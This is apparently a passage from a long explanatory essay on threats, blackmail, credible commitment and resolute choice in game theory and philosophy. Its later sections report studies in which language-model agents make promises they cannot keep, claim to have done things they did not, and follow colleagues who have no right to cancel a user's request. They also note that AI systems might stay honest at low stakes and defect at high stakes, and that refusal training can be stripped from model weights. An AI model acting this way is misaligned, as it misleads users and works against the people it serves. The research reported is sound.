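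The counterfactual test puts some criminal law in the same category as blackmail. Prisons are expensive, and a state that punished thieves only to deter theft would have no reason to punish them if it knew that nobody would ever be deterred. A state that also wants to give thieves what they deserve, or to keep them off the streets, would punish them anyway. The test must specify who cannot be deterred, because if it is only one thief, imprisoning him may still deter others. Under the communication test, a penalty meant only to deter is a threat to a would-be thief, because he would be better off if the state could not tell him about it.

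### Final prices and desperate buyers

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and $15,000 to its owner, and they would normally settle on $17,500. The owner binds herself to a take-it-or-leave-it price of $19,000, so the buyer gains $1,000 by accepting and nothing by refusing. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is no sale, where the buyer's gain *n* is zero, but a threat if the baseline is the $17,500 sale, where *n* is $2,500.

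The other tests give mixed results in the same way. If the owner knew that the buyer would not buy at any price, she would keep the house, as she says she will if he refuses. If she knew only that he would never pay more than $17,500, she would sell it to him for that. The buyer would rather hear from the owner than not, but he would prefer that she could not tell him about her commitment. Armstrong's later post *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* treats blowing up a deal as brinkmanship and uses the default point to distinguish it from extortion.

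It is too broad to define extortion as any proposal that the target would have gained by committing in advance to refuse, because this includes some ordinary asking prices. Schelling's house buyer, for example, gained by making a bet that committed him to refuse the seller's ordinary price.

Suppose a shopkeeper usually sells bottled water for $2 but asks $40 from a customer who is dangerously thirsty and can't get water anywhere else. She has plenty of stock and raises the price only because he is desperate. Compared with the usual price, this is a threat. Under Frankfurt's baseline it is an offer, because the customer would have had no water if the shop had never existed. But Frankfurt made an exception for a seller who has the buyer "in his power", and counted that seller's proposal as a threat. This requires that the buyer needs the good, can't easily get it elsewhere and faces an unfair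 price. The exception fits most people's reaction to the case, but it brings back a moral judgment, since someone has to decide whether $40 is unfair.

The counterfactual test counts the shopkeeper's $40 price as a threat if she would sell the customer water for $2 once she knew he would never pay more. The price is not a threat if she has one bottle left and someone else is willing to pay $40, because she would then refuse to sell it to him for $2 anyway. The communication test treats both cases as offers, because the customer is better off hearing a price of $40 than getting no water.

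It may also matter who made the person receiving the offer desperate. If an employer offers a bare living to someone stranded on an island, and has been stopping people from building boats, Zimmerman would compare the job with the life the worker could have had after leaving, and call the offer coercive. The encyclopedia replies that keeping the worker on the island is coercive, and that the job offer merely exploits this coercion.

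### The sale of silence

A photographer has a picture of two people having an affair. In many legal systems he may lawfully publish it, and he may charge money for his photographs. But if he asks the couple to pay him not to publish it, he commits blackmail. Legal scholars call this the paradox of blackmail, because two acts that are lawful separately become a crime in combination. Contracts to keep a secret are not generally illegal, and companies routinely use non-disclosure agreements.

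The paradox arises if the baseline is what the couple can legally demand. They have no legal right to the photographer's silence, so he seems to be offering them something extra. One way to resolve the paradox is to use a moral standard stricter than the law. According to the encyclopedia, Mitchell Berman holds that a coercive threat is immoral if the threatened act would be immoral. Publishing a picture just to hurt someone may be lawful but wrong. This explanation works less well if publishing would do some good, for example by exposing a politician's lies. In that case it is the voters who have a complaint, because they lose the information when the politician pays.

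The law generally forbids the photographer from demanding money to suppress the picture, but the counterfactual test counts such a demand as blackmail only in some cases. Suppose a newspaper would pay $2,000 for the picture. The photographer would then publish it even if he knew the couple would never pay, so he is offering them a service when he asks for $3,000 to suppress it. If no newspaper would buy it, he would gain nothing by publishing, and the same demand would be blackmail.

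Armstrong uses the photographer to show how far back the question can go. The photographer may have caught the couple in the background of another picture, or he may wait in places where people have affairs because he hopes to sell them their photographs. In the second case, he would have had no picture to sell if he had known beforehand that couples never pay. In Armstrong's last variation, no photographer looks for affairs on purpose, but those who work away from places where people have affairs can't make a living and change jobs. None of the remaining photographers set out to blackmail anyone, yet they are in business only because couples pay. This suggests a practical reason for a general ban, because a ban removes the profit from collecting secrets even when nobody can prove why a particular photographer was there.

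The table gives each test's answer for the six cases.

| Case | Usual baseline | Moral baseline | Counterfactual test | Communication test | What the disagreement turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike after a contract expires | Threat | No threat | Threat, unless the workers would leave anyway | Threat, unless they would leave anyway | Whether the employer can count on having a workforce |
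| Boycott | Threat | No threat | Threat, unless the customers would stay away anyway | Threat, unless they would stay away anyway | Whether the shop can count on past custom |
| Prison for theft | No threat if the law is long-standing | No threat | Threat if the only aim is to deter | Threat if the only aim is to deter | Whether the baseline includes the law |
| Final price of $19,000 | Threat if they would normally settle on $17,500 | No threat | Threat if the owner would accept less | No threat | Whether the baseline is no sale or the usual bargain |
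| $40 water for a desperate buyer | Threat | Threat if the price is unfair | Threat if the seller would accept $2 | No threat | Whether the baseline is no water, water for $2 or a fair price |
| Silence about an affair | Threat if secrets usually stay secret | No threat if he has a right to publish | Threat, unless he would publish anyway | Threat, unless he would publish anyway | Whether the baseline is publication, silence or no photograph |

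### What depends on the definition

Some decision theorists favour a rule such as "accept trades, refuse blackmail", on the grounds that nobody gains by threatening an agent that never gives in. An agent cannot apply this rule without a baseline against which to judge an offer. Suppose a house owner commits to a price of $19,000, and the buyer values the house at $20,000. A buyer whose baseline is no sale accepts and gains $1,000, but one whose baseline is the usual price of $17,500 sees the demand as blackmail and refuses. If the owner then keeps to her commitment, they lose the $5,000 that a sale would have been worth to them together.

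Such a rule also gives a threatener a reason to change the baseline or misrepresent it. Armstrong describes negotiators who say they would like to be reasonable but can't control their army, or that their president is crazy. They present the harm as the default and ask for help in preventing it. An agent that can alter its own preferences could change the baseline itself. If Alice made herself enjoy Bob's ruin enough to outweigh the $500, she would press the button whether or not he might pay, and her demand would no longer count as blackmail under the counterfactual test. Bob could still ask whether she would have changed herself if she had known from the start that he would never pay, but to answer that he would need to know her history as well as her present motives.

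Armstrong thinks that settling on some default matters more than finding the right one, because people can adjust their plans once they know what it is. This is reasonable for prices and employment contracts, where custom and law can supply a default, but less helpful between rivals with no shared authority. In the Cuban missile crisis, as Armstrong describes it, the Americans assumed that there should be no nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviets assumed that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Each government could have resolved to refuse blackmail and concluded that the other was the blackmailer.

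## Credibility: what makes others believe a commitment

Blackmail and ordinary offers both influence the other party only if they expect the speaker to follow through, though they don't have to be certain. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a 1959 lecture later issued by the RAND Corporation, treats a threat as a game in which the target complies or resists and the threatener then punishes or lets the matter drop. The target must judge how likely the punishment is.

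### How much the target must believe

In the threat game from the first section, the target loses 4 by giving in. If it refuses, it loses 6 when the threatener does the harm and nothing otherwise. If the chance of the harm is *q*, the target loses 6*q* on average by refusing, so it should give in only if *q* is above 4/6. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* illustrates the same rule with a loss of 20 for complying and 100 for the punishment, which gives a threshold of 1/5.

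A threatener can therefore make up for weak credibility by asking for less. If the target would lose only 2 by giving in, the threshold falls from 4/6 to 2/6. Doubling the harm to 12 lowers the threshold by the same amount, but inflicting the larger harm may also hurt the threatener more, and the target may then think the threatener is less likely to do it.

Ellsberg's first example was a robbery in New York in December 1958. A woman handed a bank teller a note claiming that her glass held acid and that two men were with her, and the teller gave her $3,420. He stood to lose very little by handing over the bank's money and a great deal if the note was true, so even a small chance that it was true was enough. (She dropped the bag on the pavement outside, and ran away when somebody tried to give it back.)

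Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, asked how high the probability *q* of an American nuclear strike would have to seem before the Soviet Union preferred to strike first. Suppose it values peace at 100, striking first at 40 and suffering the first strike at 0. Waiting is then worth 100(1 − *q*), so it strikes if *q* is above 60%. If suffering the first strike would instead be worth −100, the threshold drops to 30%. Ellsberg therefore objected to placing unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. Few would survive a surprise attack, so they would do little to deter one, but they would make an American first strike much worse for the Soviets and so give them more reason to strike first.

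Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat plausible: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, making the target unsure what the threatener's rational choice would be, and being or appearing irrational.

### Forfeits and lost options

A forfeit works by changing the threatener's own payoffs. In the threat game, doing the harm after a refusal lowers the threatener's payoff by 1, while backing down leaves it unchanged. If the threatener has posted a forfeit of 2 that it loses by backing down, it prefers to do the harm. A target can use a penalty in the same way. Schelling gives the example of a former English law that made it a grave offence to buy off pirates on the coast.

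A commitment backed by a forfeit can fail if whoever would collect the forfeit agrees to release the person who made it. Schelling's house buyer bet $5,000 with a third party that he would pay no more than $16,000, but the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release him. If the third party refuses, the seller threatens to sell at $16,000, in which case the bet pays nothing. The third party does better by taking the money, and the buyer is then no longer committed. The buyer could make this harder by betting with many people, or with a firm whose business depends on never renegotiating, though his credibility would then depend on the firm's.

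An agent can make a commitment credible by removing its option to back down, because then the other side has no one to buy off. For example, a government's negotiators may be able to hold firm because the law fixes their position and the legislature won't meet again in time to change it. Removing an option can also protect people from threats. In Schelling's most familiar example, the secret ballot prevents voters from proving how they voted, so nobody can usefully threaten them over it.

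Someone who removes an option can't recover it if they misjudged the situation, and removing it achieves nothing if the other side doesn't know. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* describes a Soviet system, presumably built during the Cold War, that could launch a nuclear retaliation based on sensor readings alone. The Soviets hardly mentioned it to outsiders, which wasted much of its value as a deterrent. Unusual weather has also nearly caused nuclear forces to launch by mistake.

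### Delegating to someone with other incentives

A principal who would back down from a threat can make it credible by appointing an agent who wouldn't. Schelling pointed out that an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. John Vickers (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) turned this idea into a theory of strategic delegation, in which owners first choose their managers' incentives and the managers then compete.

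In the market from the section on commitment, two firms choose quantities and the price is 12 minus the total. If both managers maximize profit, each firm produces 4 and earns 16. Suppose one owner publicly promises her manager a bonus that makes each unit sold worth 3 more to him than its price. He now produces 6, the rival cuts back to 3, and the first firm earns 18 before the bonus, which the owner can offset by lowering his basic salary. She gets the leader's profit even though both managers choose at the same time.

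However, the rival's owner can do the same. If each owner chooses the best bonus against the other's, both bonuses are worth 2.4 per unit, and each firm produces 4.8 units and earns 11.52, which is less than it would earn if neither owner could delegate.

Delegation also works only if the rival believes in the contract. An owner who announces a large bonus and privately tells the manager to ignore it gains the same advantage if the rival believes the announcement, so a careful rival will discount it. Leskelä raises this problem for AI systems, arguing that a delegate as complicated as its principal, and different only in its goals, may be just as hard for outsiders to predict.

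### Reputation and the chain-store paradox

An agent that will face similar situations again has a reason to carry out a threat now, even if doing so hurts it. This is harder to explain if everyone knows when the last such situation will come. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) imagined a chain with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war.

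| In each town | Chain | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 5 | 1 |
| The rival enters and the chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| The rival enters and the chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

*Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, uses backward induction to show that all 20 rivals enter and the chain never fights. In the last town the chain has no later rivals to scare, so it shares the market. The 20th rival already knows this, so a price war in the 19th town can't influence that rival, and the chain shares in the 19th town too. The same argument applies to every earlier town. Yet most people would advise the chain to fight early, because if fighting the first three rivals scared off the other 17, the chain would earn 85, compared with 40 from sharing every market. Selten found the backward induction result so hard to believe as an account of what people would do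 that he thought a theory of limited rationality was necessary.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, explained deterrence while still assuming that players are rational. They dropped the assumption that rivals know the chain store's payoffs for certain. If there is a small chance that the chain is "tough" and prefers a price war, an ordinary chain can benefit from being mistaken for a tough one.

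With Selten's payoffs, a rival gets 1 by staying out. If it enters, it gets 0 if there is a price war and 2 if there isn't, so it stays out if the chance of a price war is above 1/2. In the last town only a tough chain fights, so the last rival stays out only if it believes the chance that the chain is tough is above 1/2.

Suppose two towns are left and the chance that the chain is tough is 1/3. An ordinary chain that fights loses 2 in this town but gains 3 in the next if the last rival stays out. In equilibrium, it fights half the time. Out of every six chains, two are tough and fight, and two of the four ordinary ones also fight. The first rival would therefore face a 4/6 chance of a price war if it entered, so it stays out, though it would enter if only tough chains fought. If it did enter by mistake and met a price war, the last rival would think the chain equally likely to be tough or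 ordinary. The last rival would then be indifferent between entering and staying out, and would stay out two times in three. This gives an ordinary chain an average gain of 2 from fighting, which equals the cost of the price war.

With two towns left, the next rival stays out if the chance that the chain is tough is above 1/4, and each additional town halves that threshold. With all 20 towns left, a chance of one in a million is enough to deter the first rival. If the chance is 1%, the first 14 rivals stay out without a fight, and an ordinary chain earns 82 on average instead of 40.

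Reputation models explain well why a little doubt about an agent's motives can make its threats credible, and they make Ellsberg's advice to appear irrational more precise. Schelling had already observed that a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless someone gives him $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. But the result depends on which kinds of irrationality people consider possible, and the models take that as given. In the chain-store game, where a firm faces possible competitors in one town after another, deterrence also weakens as the firm nears the last town.

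Reputation also supports a commitment only if other parties can see whether it is kept. A union that negotiates with many employers can say that a concession to one would hurt it with the rest, while an employer with one plant and one union cannot make this argument. Schelling mentions that the employer can defend itself by making the outcome hard to compare with the union's demand, for example by offering fringe benefits instead of part of the wage. Secret terms would have a similar effect.

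### Commitment mechanisms for AI systems

Leskelä, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, surveyed the ways advanced AI systems might make commitments to one another. The table lists the main ones.

| Mechanism | Why others might believe the commitment | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Readable design | They can inspect how the system makes decisions | Systems that come out of large-scale training are opaque, and one could arrange something elsewhere before the inspection |
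| Joint arbitrator | Several systems build a far more capable one to judge their intentions | It may cost more than the agreements are worth |
| Chains of trust | Two systems that can't assess each other both trust a third | The links depend on accidents of design and history |
| Automatic device | It is simple enough to check | It can't handle complicated agreements and may misfire |
| Delegate | Its own goals favour keeping the commitment | It may be as opaque as its principal |
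| Repeated dealings | Breaking a promise loses future business | A system can be honest while the stakes are low and defect when they are high |

Repeated dealings are a weaker source of credibility for AI systems than for most firms. If systems are competing to expand, the largest prize may come late, and winning it may eliminate everyone who could have punished the winner. A long record of honesty in small matters is then weak evidence that a system will be honest in a large one. Systems with readable designs could make the conditional commitments between programs covered in a later section, but Leskelä expected early advanced systems to be about as hard to read as human brains.

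Leskelä also argues that promises may be easier to make credible than threats, since many of these mechanisms need the other party's help. A trading partner has a reason to spend time verifying a promise, while the target of a threat has a reason not to check it, because a threatener that can't get its threat verified may not bother to make it. Simple automatic devices are the exception. They suit destructive threats well, since a target can easily understand a bomb on a timer, but they are poorly suited to complex trade agreements.

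### What an observer has to check

If one party shows another the code of the system that will act for it, the observer still has to establish that this code will actually run, that nobody will change it afterwards, and that the party has no second system that will act differently. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses these problems for states that want to prove what their AI systems won't do. Anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can easily undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so checking the original model isn't enough. Ruling out hidden systems could require tracking large amounts of computing power across an entire country. A system that keeps the promise might also help build a successor that breaks it.

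Smart contracts can make some commitments credible. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can read the program, all the computers run the same code, and its author can't change it unless the code allows changes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains a player 1 point. If both players deposit 2 points with a contract that confiscates a defector's deposit, each does better by cooperating. But the contract can't detect what the players do outside the blockchain, so someone has to report it, and a player who can bribe or deceive the reporter can defect without losing the deposit. A player may also be able to defect through another company that has deposited nothing.

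Some early contracts of this kind failed even on the blockchain itself. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on a contract on the Ethereum network, and withdrew about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency. Most of the network's users then agreed to alter the ledger and return the money. The contract had allowed something its developers never intended, and a supposedly irreversible rule could be reversed if enough people wanted it.

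*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Crapis and colleagues, 2023) describes another weakness, which is that whoever decides the order of transactions can profit by seeing other people's transactions before they take effect and inserting their own first. The paper treats this as a warning that commitment schemes for AI agents need testing against opponents with real money at stake. Later thefts confirmed that reading the code is not enough. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit by tampering with the software its staff used to approve transfers. Their screens showed a routine transfer, but the transaction they approved replaced the code that controlled the wallet.

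### Promising not to exploit an AI lead

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. A rival that doubted this might attack first, while it still could. They distinguish costly signals, which persuade because the state accepts a loss, from what they call foreclosure guarantees, which remove the option of exploiting the lead.

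The model shows why a sacrifice may not prove good intentions. Suppose each side would lose 30 in a preventive war, and the rival would lose 100 if exploited. The rival then attacks if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 30%. An aggressive United States would gain 50 by exploiting its lead, and a restrained one would gain nothing. If the government gives up 20 up front to show goodwill and this prevents the war, a restrained government ends up with −20 instead of −30, and an aggressive one with 30 instead of −30. The aggressive government gains more from the gesture, so the rival can't take it as evidence of restraint.

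A penalty that applies only if the United States exploits its lead can work better, if it is large enough. With a penalty of 20, an aggressive government would still gain 30 by exploiting the lead. With a penalty of 60, it would lose 10, so it would hold back. Both kinds of government would accept the penalty to avoid a war, so the rival doesn't learn which kind it faces, but it can expect neither to exploit the lead.

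The penalty has to remain large after AI has transformed the country that faces it. A sum that would hurt the United States today might be trivial if AI made it vastly richer, and other countries' disapproval might not matter to a state that no longer needed them. Its leaders' aims could also change. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many of the United States' AI chips in another country, where Americans could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. An aggressive government might try to recover the chips by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival.

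Removing the option would avoid the problem of choosing a penalty but is technically much harder. AI systems would have to be unable or unwilling to help with exploitation, even though ordinary research can produce results with military uses. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon would need a reliable way to tell whether an attack had happened, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. A weapon that switches itself off outside a certain area is more promising because it only has to determine where it is, which is easier to check.

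Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance would be very difficult if a rival were sure that the United States would gain a decisive lead and want to exploit it. They think real rivals would be less sure, which makes modest measures more useful than they look. In the example above, lowering the rival's estimate from 40% to 25% would prevent the war.

### Promises by language-model agents

The theory so far concerns whether an agent will want to keep its word. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied agents that are unable to keep it. For example, a chatbot with no scheduling tool that promises to send a reminder tomorrow is making a promise it can't keep, because it won't run again until the user writes.

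In one study, four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 8 to 14 billion parameters received 293 requests, such as to set a reminder or remember something for next time. The models had no tools, basic tools such as a clock, or basic tools plus a scheduler, a memory store or a way to pass requests to human staff. With no tools and no information about when they would run, the models failed in 45.9% of responses. In 37.2% they promised something they had no means of doing, and in 8.7% they claimed to have done something they hadn't. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a failure rate of only 4.4%, mostly because it said what it couldn't do.

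The 45.9% is probably too high an estimate for ordinary use. GPT-6.1 Sol graded the responses, including its own, and counted more failures than human annotators did. Without any of the disputed cases, the open-weight figure is still at least 31.5%. Also, more than half the requests came from handwritten templates, which produced more failures than the requests taken from a collection of voice-assistant commands.

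Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. Telling the models the facts about when they run and what they remember cut the failure rate without tools to 25.0%, but made no difference when a scheduler was available. Detailed instructions to use the right tool or admit the limitation reduced failures by 40.6 percentage points without tools, but by only 4.4 with a scheduler, where the share of achievable requests that the models refused also rose by 8.8 points. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the bad ones worked best, reducing failures by 42.5 points without tools and 12.5 with a scheduler. But none of the remedies reliably made the models use the scheduler, so they mostly replaced false promises with honest refusals.

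An agent that can keep a promise also has to know who may cancel it. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 1,440 scripted workplace chats in which an assistant promises one person, say Alice, to do something once a condition is met, such as booking a room when an agenda is final. In most of the chats, someone then tries to cancel the promise. Under the rule they adopt, only Alice, someone she names, or someone authorized by the employer's policy can release the assistant, regardless of rank.

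The six models made opposite mistakes. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged Alice's own cancellation and then booked the room anyway in 69% of runs. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least 67% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%. Some of the dropped promises were forgotten, since Qwen3.8-27B also dropped 31% of promises that nobody had cancelled, but that is far below the 89% it dropped when a colleague told it to.

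A paragraph of policy explaining who may cancel a promise largely stopped the larger models from obeying colleagues who had no right to cancel it, but the smaller models still lost track of whether the promise stood. Wei and colleagues gave five of the models a ledger in which to record each promise and any change to it. Without the policy, Qwen3.5-9B carried out 67% of the promises that Alice or her delegate had cancelled, and the ledger cut this to 6%. But all five models often recorded unauthorized cancellations in the ledger and then acted on them. The smaller GPT-6 Luna gained most from having both the policy and the ledger, handling 83% of the cases correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone and 43% with the ledger alone.

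## Resoluteness: keeping a commitment that no longer pays

Forfeits, lost options and reputations make a commitment credible by giving the agent a reason to keep it. Suppose instead that an agent has already received whatever the commitment could bring, would now be worse off keeping its word, and faces no punishment for backing out. If backing out is rational, anyone who can foresee this won't rely on the commitment, and the agent never gets the benefit. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a rational agent can escape this problem.

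### Three cases

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers someone $1 million for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. If a scanner detects the intention at midnight, the money arrives in the morning, hours before the person is due to drink. The person may then decide not to drink and still keep the money. If a day's illness is as bad as losing $10,000, the payoffs are as follows.

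| | Drinks | Doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended to drink at midnight** | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Didn't intend to drink** | −$10,000 | $0 |

In both rows the person does better by not drinking. But someone who plans to pour the toxin away doesn't intend to drink it, so they don't get the million. The contract also forbids tricks such as hypnosis or hiring a hitman to punish them if they don't drink. Kavka concluded that a rational person would find it extremely hard, if not impossible, to form the intention, because intentions depend on reasons for acting much as beliefs depend on evidence.

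The puzzle grew out of an earlier one about nuclear weapons. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because its rival would probably find out about a bluff. Suppose an attack would kill 100 million people, retaliation would kill 100 million more, and the intention cuts the chance of an attack from 50% to 1%. The intention then lowers the expected number of deaths from 50 million to 2 million. Yet if the attack comes anyway, retaliating kills 100 million people and saves nobody. Kavka was mainly interested in the moral problem. Forming the intention seems right even though carrying it out would be wrong, but most moralists have assumed that intending a wrong act is itself wrong. He thought few real situations would be like this, since bluffing is usually a promising option.

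The third case comes from Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. A man's car breaks down in the desert at night, and he offers the only passing driver a reward for taking him home, where he keeps his money. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does what will be worse for him. Both of them know that he won't pay once he is home, so the driver leaves him in the desert. Decision theorists now usually assume that he will die if he is left behind. In the version on the wiki page *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, he values his life at $1,000,000 and the fare is $1,000. He gets $999,000 if he is rescued and pays, $1,000,000 if he is rescued and doesn't pay, and nothing if the driver leaves him.

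### Judging each act by its consequences

On the orthodox view, the hitchhiker's position is hopeless unless he can bind himself:

1. An act is rational only if no other act open to the agent at the time has better expected consequences.
2. Once the hitchhiker is in town, he is $1,000 better off refusing to pay.
3. So it is irrational for him to pay.
4. Someone who knows that he is rational can't sincerely intend to do what he believes will be irrational.
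5. So a rational hitchhiker can't sincerely promise to pay, and a driver who can read his face leaves him in the desert.

Someone who accepts this can still recommend precommitment, but the hitchhiker may have no way to bind himself. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, adds that a procrastinator may put off setting up the device that would stop him from procrastinating.

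### Gauthier's alternative

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that if rational people end up stranded in the desert, the orthodox account of rationality must be mistaken. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adapts a story from Hume about two farmers. One needs help with his harvest next week, and his neighbour will need help a week later. The first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so his reputation doesn't matter to him. He gets 5 by harvesting alone, 8 if they help each other, and 10 if he accepts help and gives none. The neighbour can tell whether he is sincere. Gauthier's argument runs roughly like this:

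1. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it leads to.
2. A farmer who keeps worthwhile assurances can give a sincere one and get 8. A farmer who judges each act by its own consequences can't, and gets 5.
3. So it is rational to deliberate in a way that leads one to keep worthwhile assurances.
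4. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating leads to it.
5. So it is rational for the farmer to return the help, although he would gain 2 by refusing.

By the same reasoning, Gauthier would drink the toxin. He points out that if the donor allowed it, it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to deliver the toxin in the morning. Deciding to drink it earns the same million without the uncomfortable night.

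He doesn't think people should keep every promise. His test compares what the agent will get by keeping an assurance with what the agent would have expected without giving one. Someone who promises to meet a friend whatever happens, then finds that the meeting clashes with an important interview, may break the promise. But someone who offers $100 for a thing the seller would have sold for $50 should still pay $100 if it is worth more than that to him, because he is still better off than if he had made no offer.

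### How Gauthier changed his mind about threats

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, a paper of 1984, Gauthier had argued that carrying out a failed threat can be rational. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the argument in steps that come to this:

1. It is rational to form an intention if forming it maximizes the agent's expected payoff.
2. Forming the intention to retaliate sometimes does so, because it will probably deter an attack.
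3. Nobody can rationally intend an irrational act.
4. So if deterrence fails, and nothing else has changed, it is rational to retaliate.

The argument can equally be reversed. If retaliating would be irrational, and nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, then it can't be rational to form the intention to retaliate, however useful that intention would be. MacIntosh also reports a reply from the philosopher Mark Vorobej, who grants that people should act on whatever disposition is best for them to have. Before an attack, the best disposition is to retaliate, but after one it is not to retaliate, since there is no longer anything to deter.

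In the threat game from the first section, the threatener gains 4 if the target gives in and loses 1 by carrying out the threat. On Gauthier's earlier view, the threat is worth making if it has more than a one-in-five chance of working, and the threatener should carry it out if it fails. Gauthier changed his view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he applied the same test to threats as to promises. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat leaves the threatener with −1, but it would have had 0 if it had never made the threat. On the later view, the threat has therefore turned out to be foolish, and carrying it out is irrational. A farmer who has to return his neighbour's help has no such reason to regret his assurance, because he has to keep it only if the neighbour helped him.

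This test also rules out some useful promises. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that returning the help will leave the farmer with 0 instead of 8. Helping each other is still worth 6.4 to him on average, compared with 5 for harvesting alone. But if returning the help would leave him with 0, keeping his word would make him worse off than if he had never given it, so he will break it. The neighbour gets 10 if they both help and 0 if only he does, so he expects 8 on average from accepting the promise. He turns it down because he gets 9 if neither helps.

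Gauthier answered by applying the test to whole policies. A farmer with a policy of keeping such promises can come out ahead, because two good harvests, each worth 3 more than harvesting alone, outweigh a bad one that loses 5. Likewise, a threatener that has gained 4 from one threat can carry out three failed ones and still be better off than if it had never threatened anyone. The exception is what he calls an apocalyptic threat, where the agent would lose more by carrying it out than the policy could ever gain. A rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat, even if it would almost certainly work. This presumably rules out many of the nuclear threats he had defended ten years earlier, and he admitted that it could leave an agent unable to save itself.

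### Rational to become, irrational to act

David Lewis accepted that it can be rational to form the intention to retaliate, but not that this makes retaliating rational. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), he argued that forming an intention and later acting on it are different acts, so the first can be right even if the second is wrong. He also thought that the paradox had nothing to do with America's actual nuclear deterrent.

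Parfit took the same position and argued for it with stranger examples. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001), a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who can see that threats are now useless, prepares to leave. Taking the drug was clearly rational. But while the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. If an act is rational whenever it comes from a useful disposition, these acts are rational too, which Parfit finds very hard to believe. He regards the acts as unwelcome side effects of a good decision.

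In another example, both answers open to Gauthier are bad. A man on a desert island has trained himself to ignore all threats, because his companion has a bomb and wants to make him a slave. This once saved his life. Then, just as a rescue party lands on the beach, the companion has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless the man hands over a coconut. If it is rational to act on a disposition that has done more good than harm overall, the man should let himself be killed. If it is rational only while having the disposition is useful, he can hand over the coconut. But by the same rule the hitchhiker can refuse to pay, since being trustworthy stops being useful to him once he reaches town. Gauthier's later test for policies includes past gains, so it seems to require the man to let himself be killed.

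Parfit adds that a belief about rationality can be useful without being true. A demon might reward people for believing that an act is rational only if the person doing it is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. Gauthier can answer this objection. He denies that the rationality of an act is independent of good deliberation in the way that truth is independent of good reasoning about evidence. On his view, whether a way of deliberating is rational depends on how well using it serves the agent's aims, not on the benefit of believing in it. The coconut case is harder for him, because dying for the coconut serves none of the man's aims.

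MacIntosh proposes changing the agent's preferences instead of the theory. If the hitchhiker came to care more about keeping his word than about $1,000, he would have an ordinary reason to pay. Since this change would save his life, his present preferences give him a reason to make it. The proposal keeps the orthodox rule for choosing acts, but it requires people to be able to change what they want. In the nuclear case, they would have to come to want to retaliate.

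### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen's 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* added a third remedy, resolute choice, to Strotz's consistent planning and precommitment. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and later follows it because she adopted it, so she doesn't need a binding device. McClennen's case is strongest where the plan is also good for the person who has to carry it out. The resolute hitchhiker pays $1,000 when he reaches town, but he would otherwise still be in the desert. A government that retaliates after a nuclear attack gets no comparable benefit from being resolute.

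Andreou defines resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with one's present preferences. She stresses that people need it in dealing with themselves. In the earlier example of someone who gives later days half weight, doing a chore today is worth −1 and doing it on any later day is worth 2. If the chore comes up every day, the person would rather do it every day than never, but would most like to skip today and start tomorrow. The next day the person has the same preference, so the chore never gets done. Andreou treats cases like this as a Prisoner's Dilemma between a person's present and future selves. She argues that if rational people can be resolute, paying to bind oneself may be needlessly roundabout.

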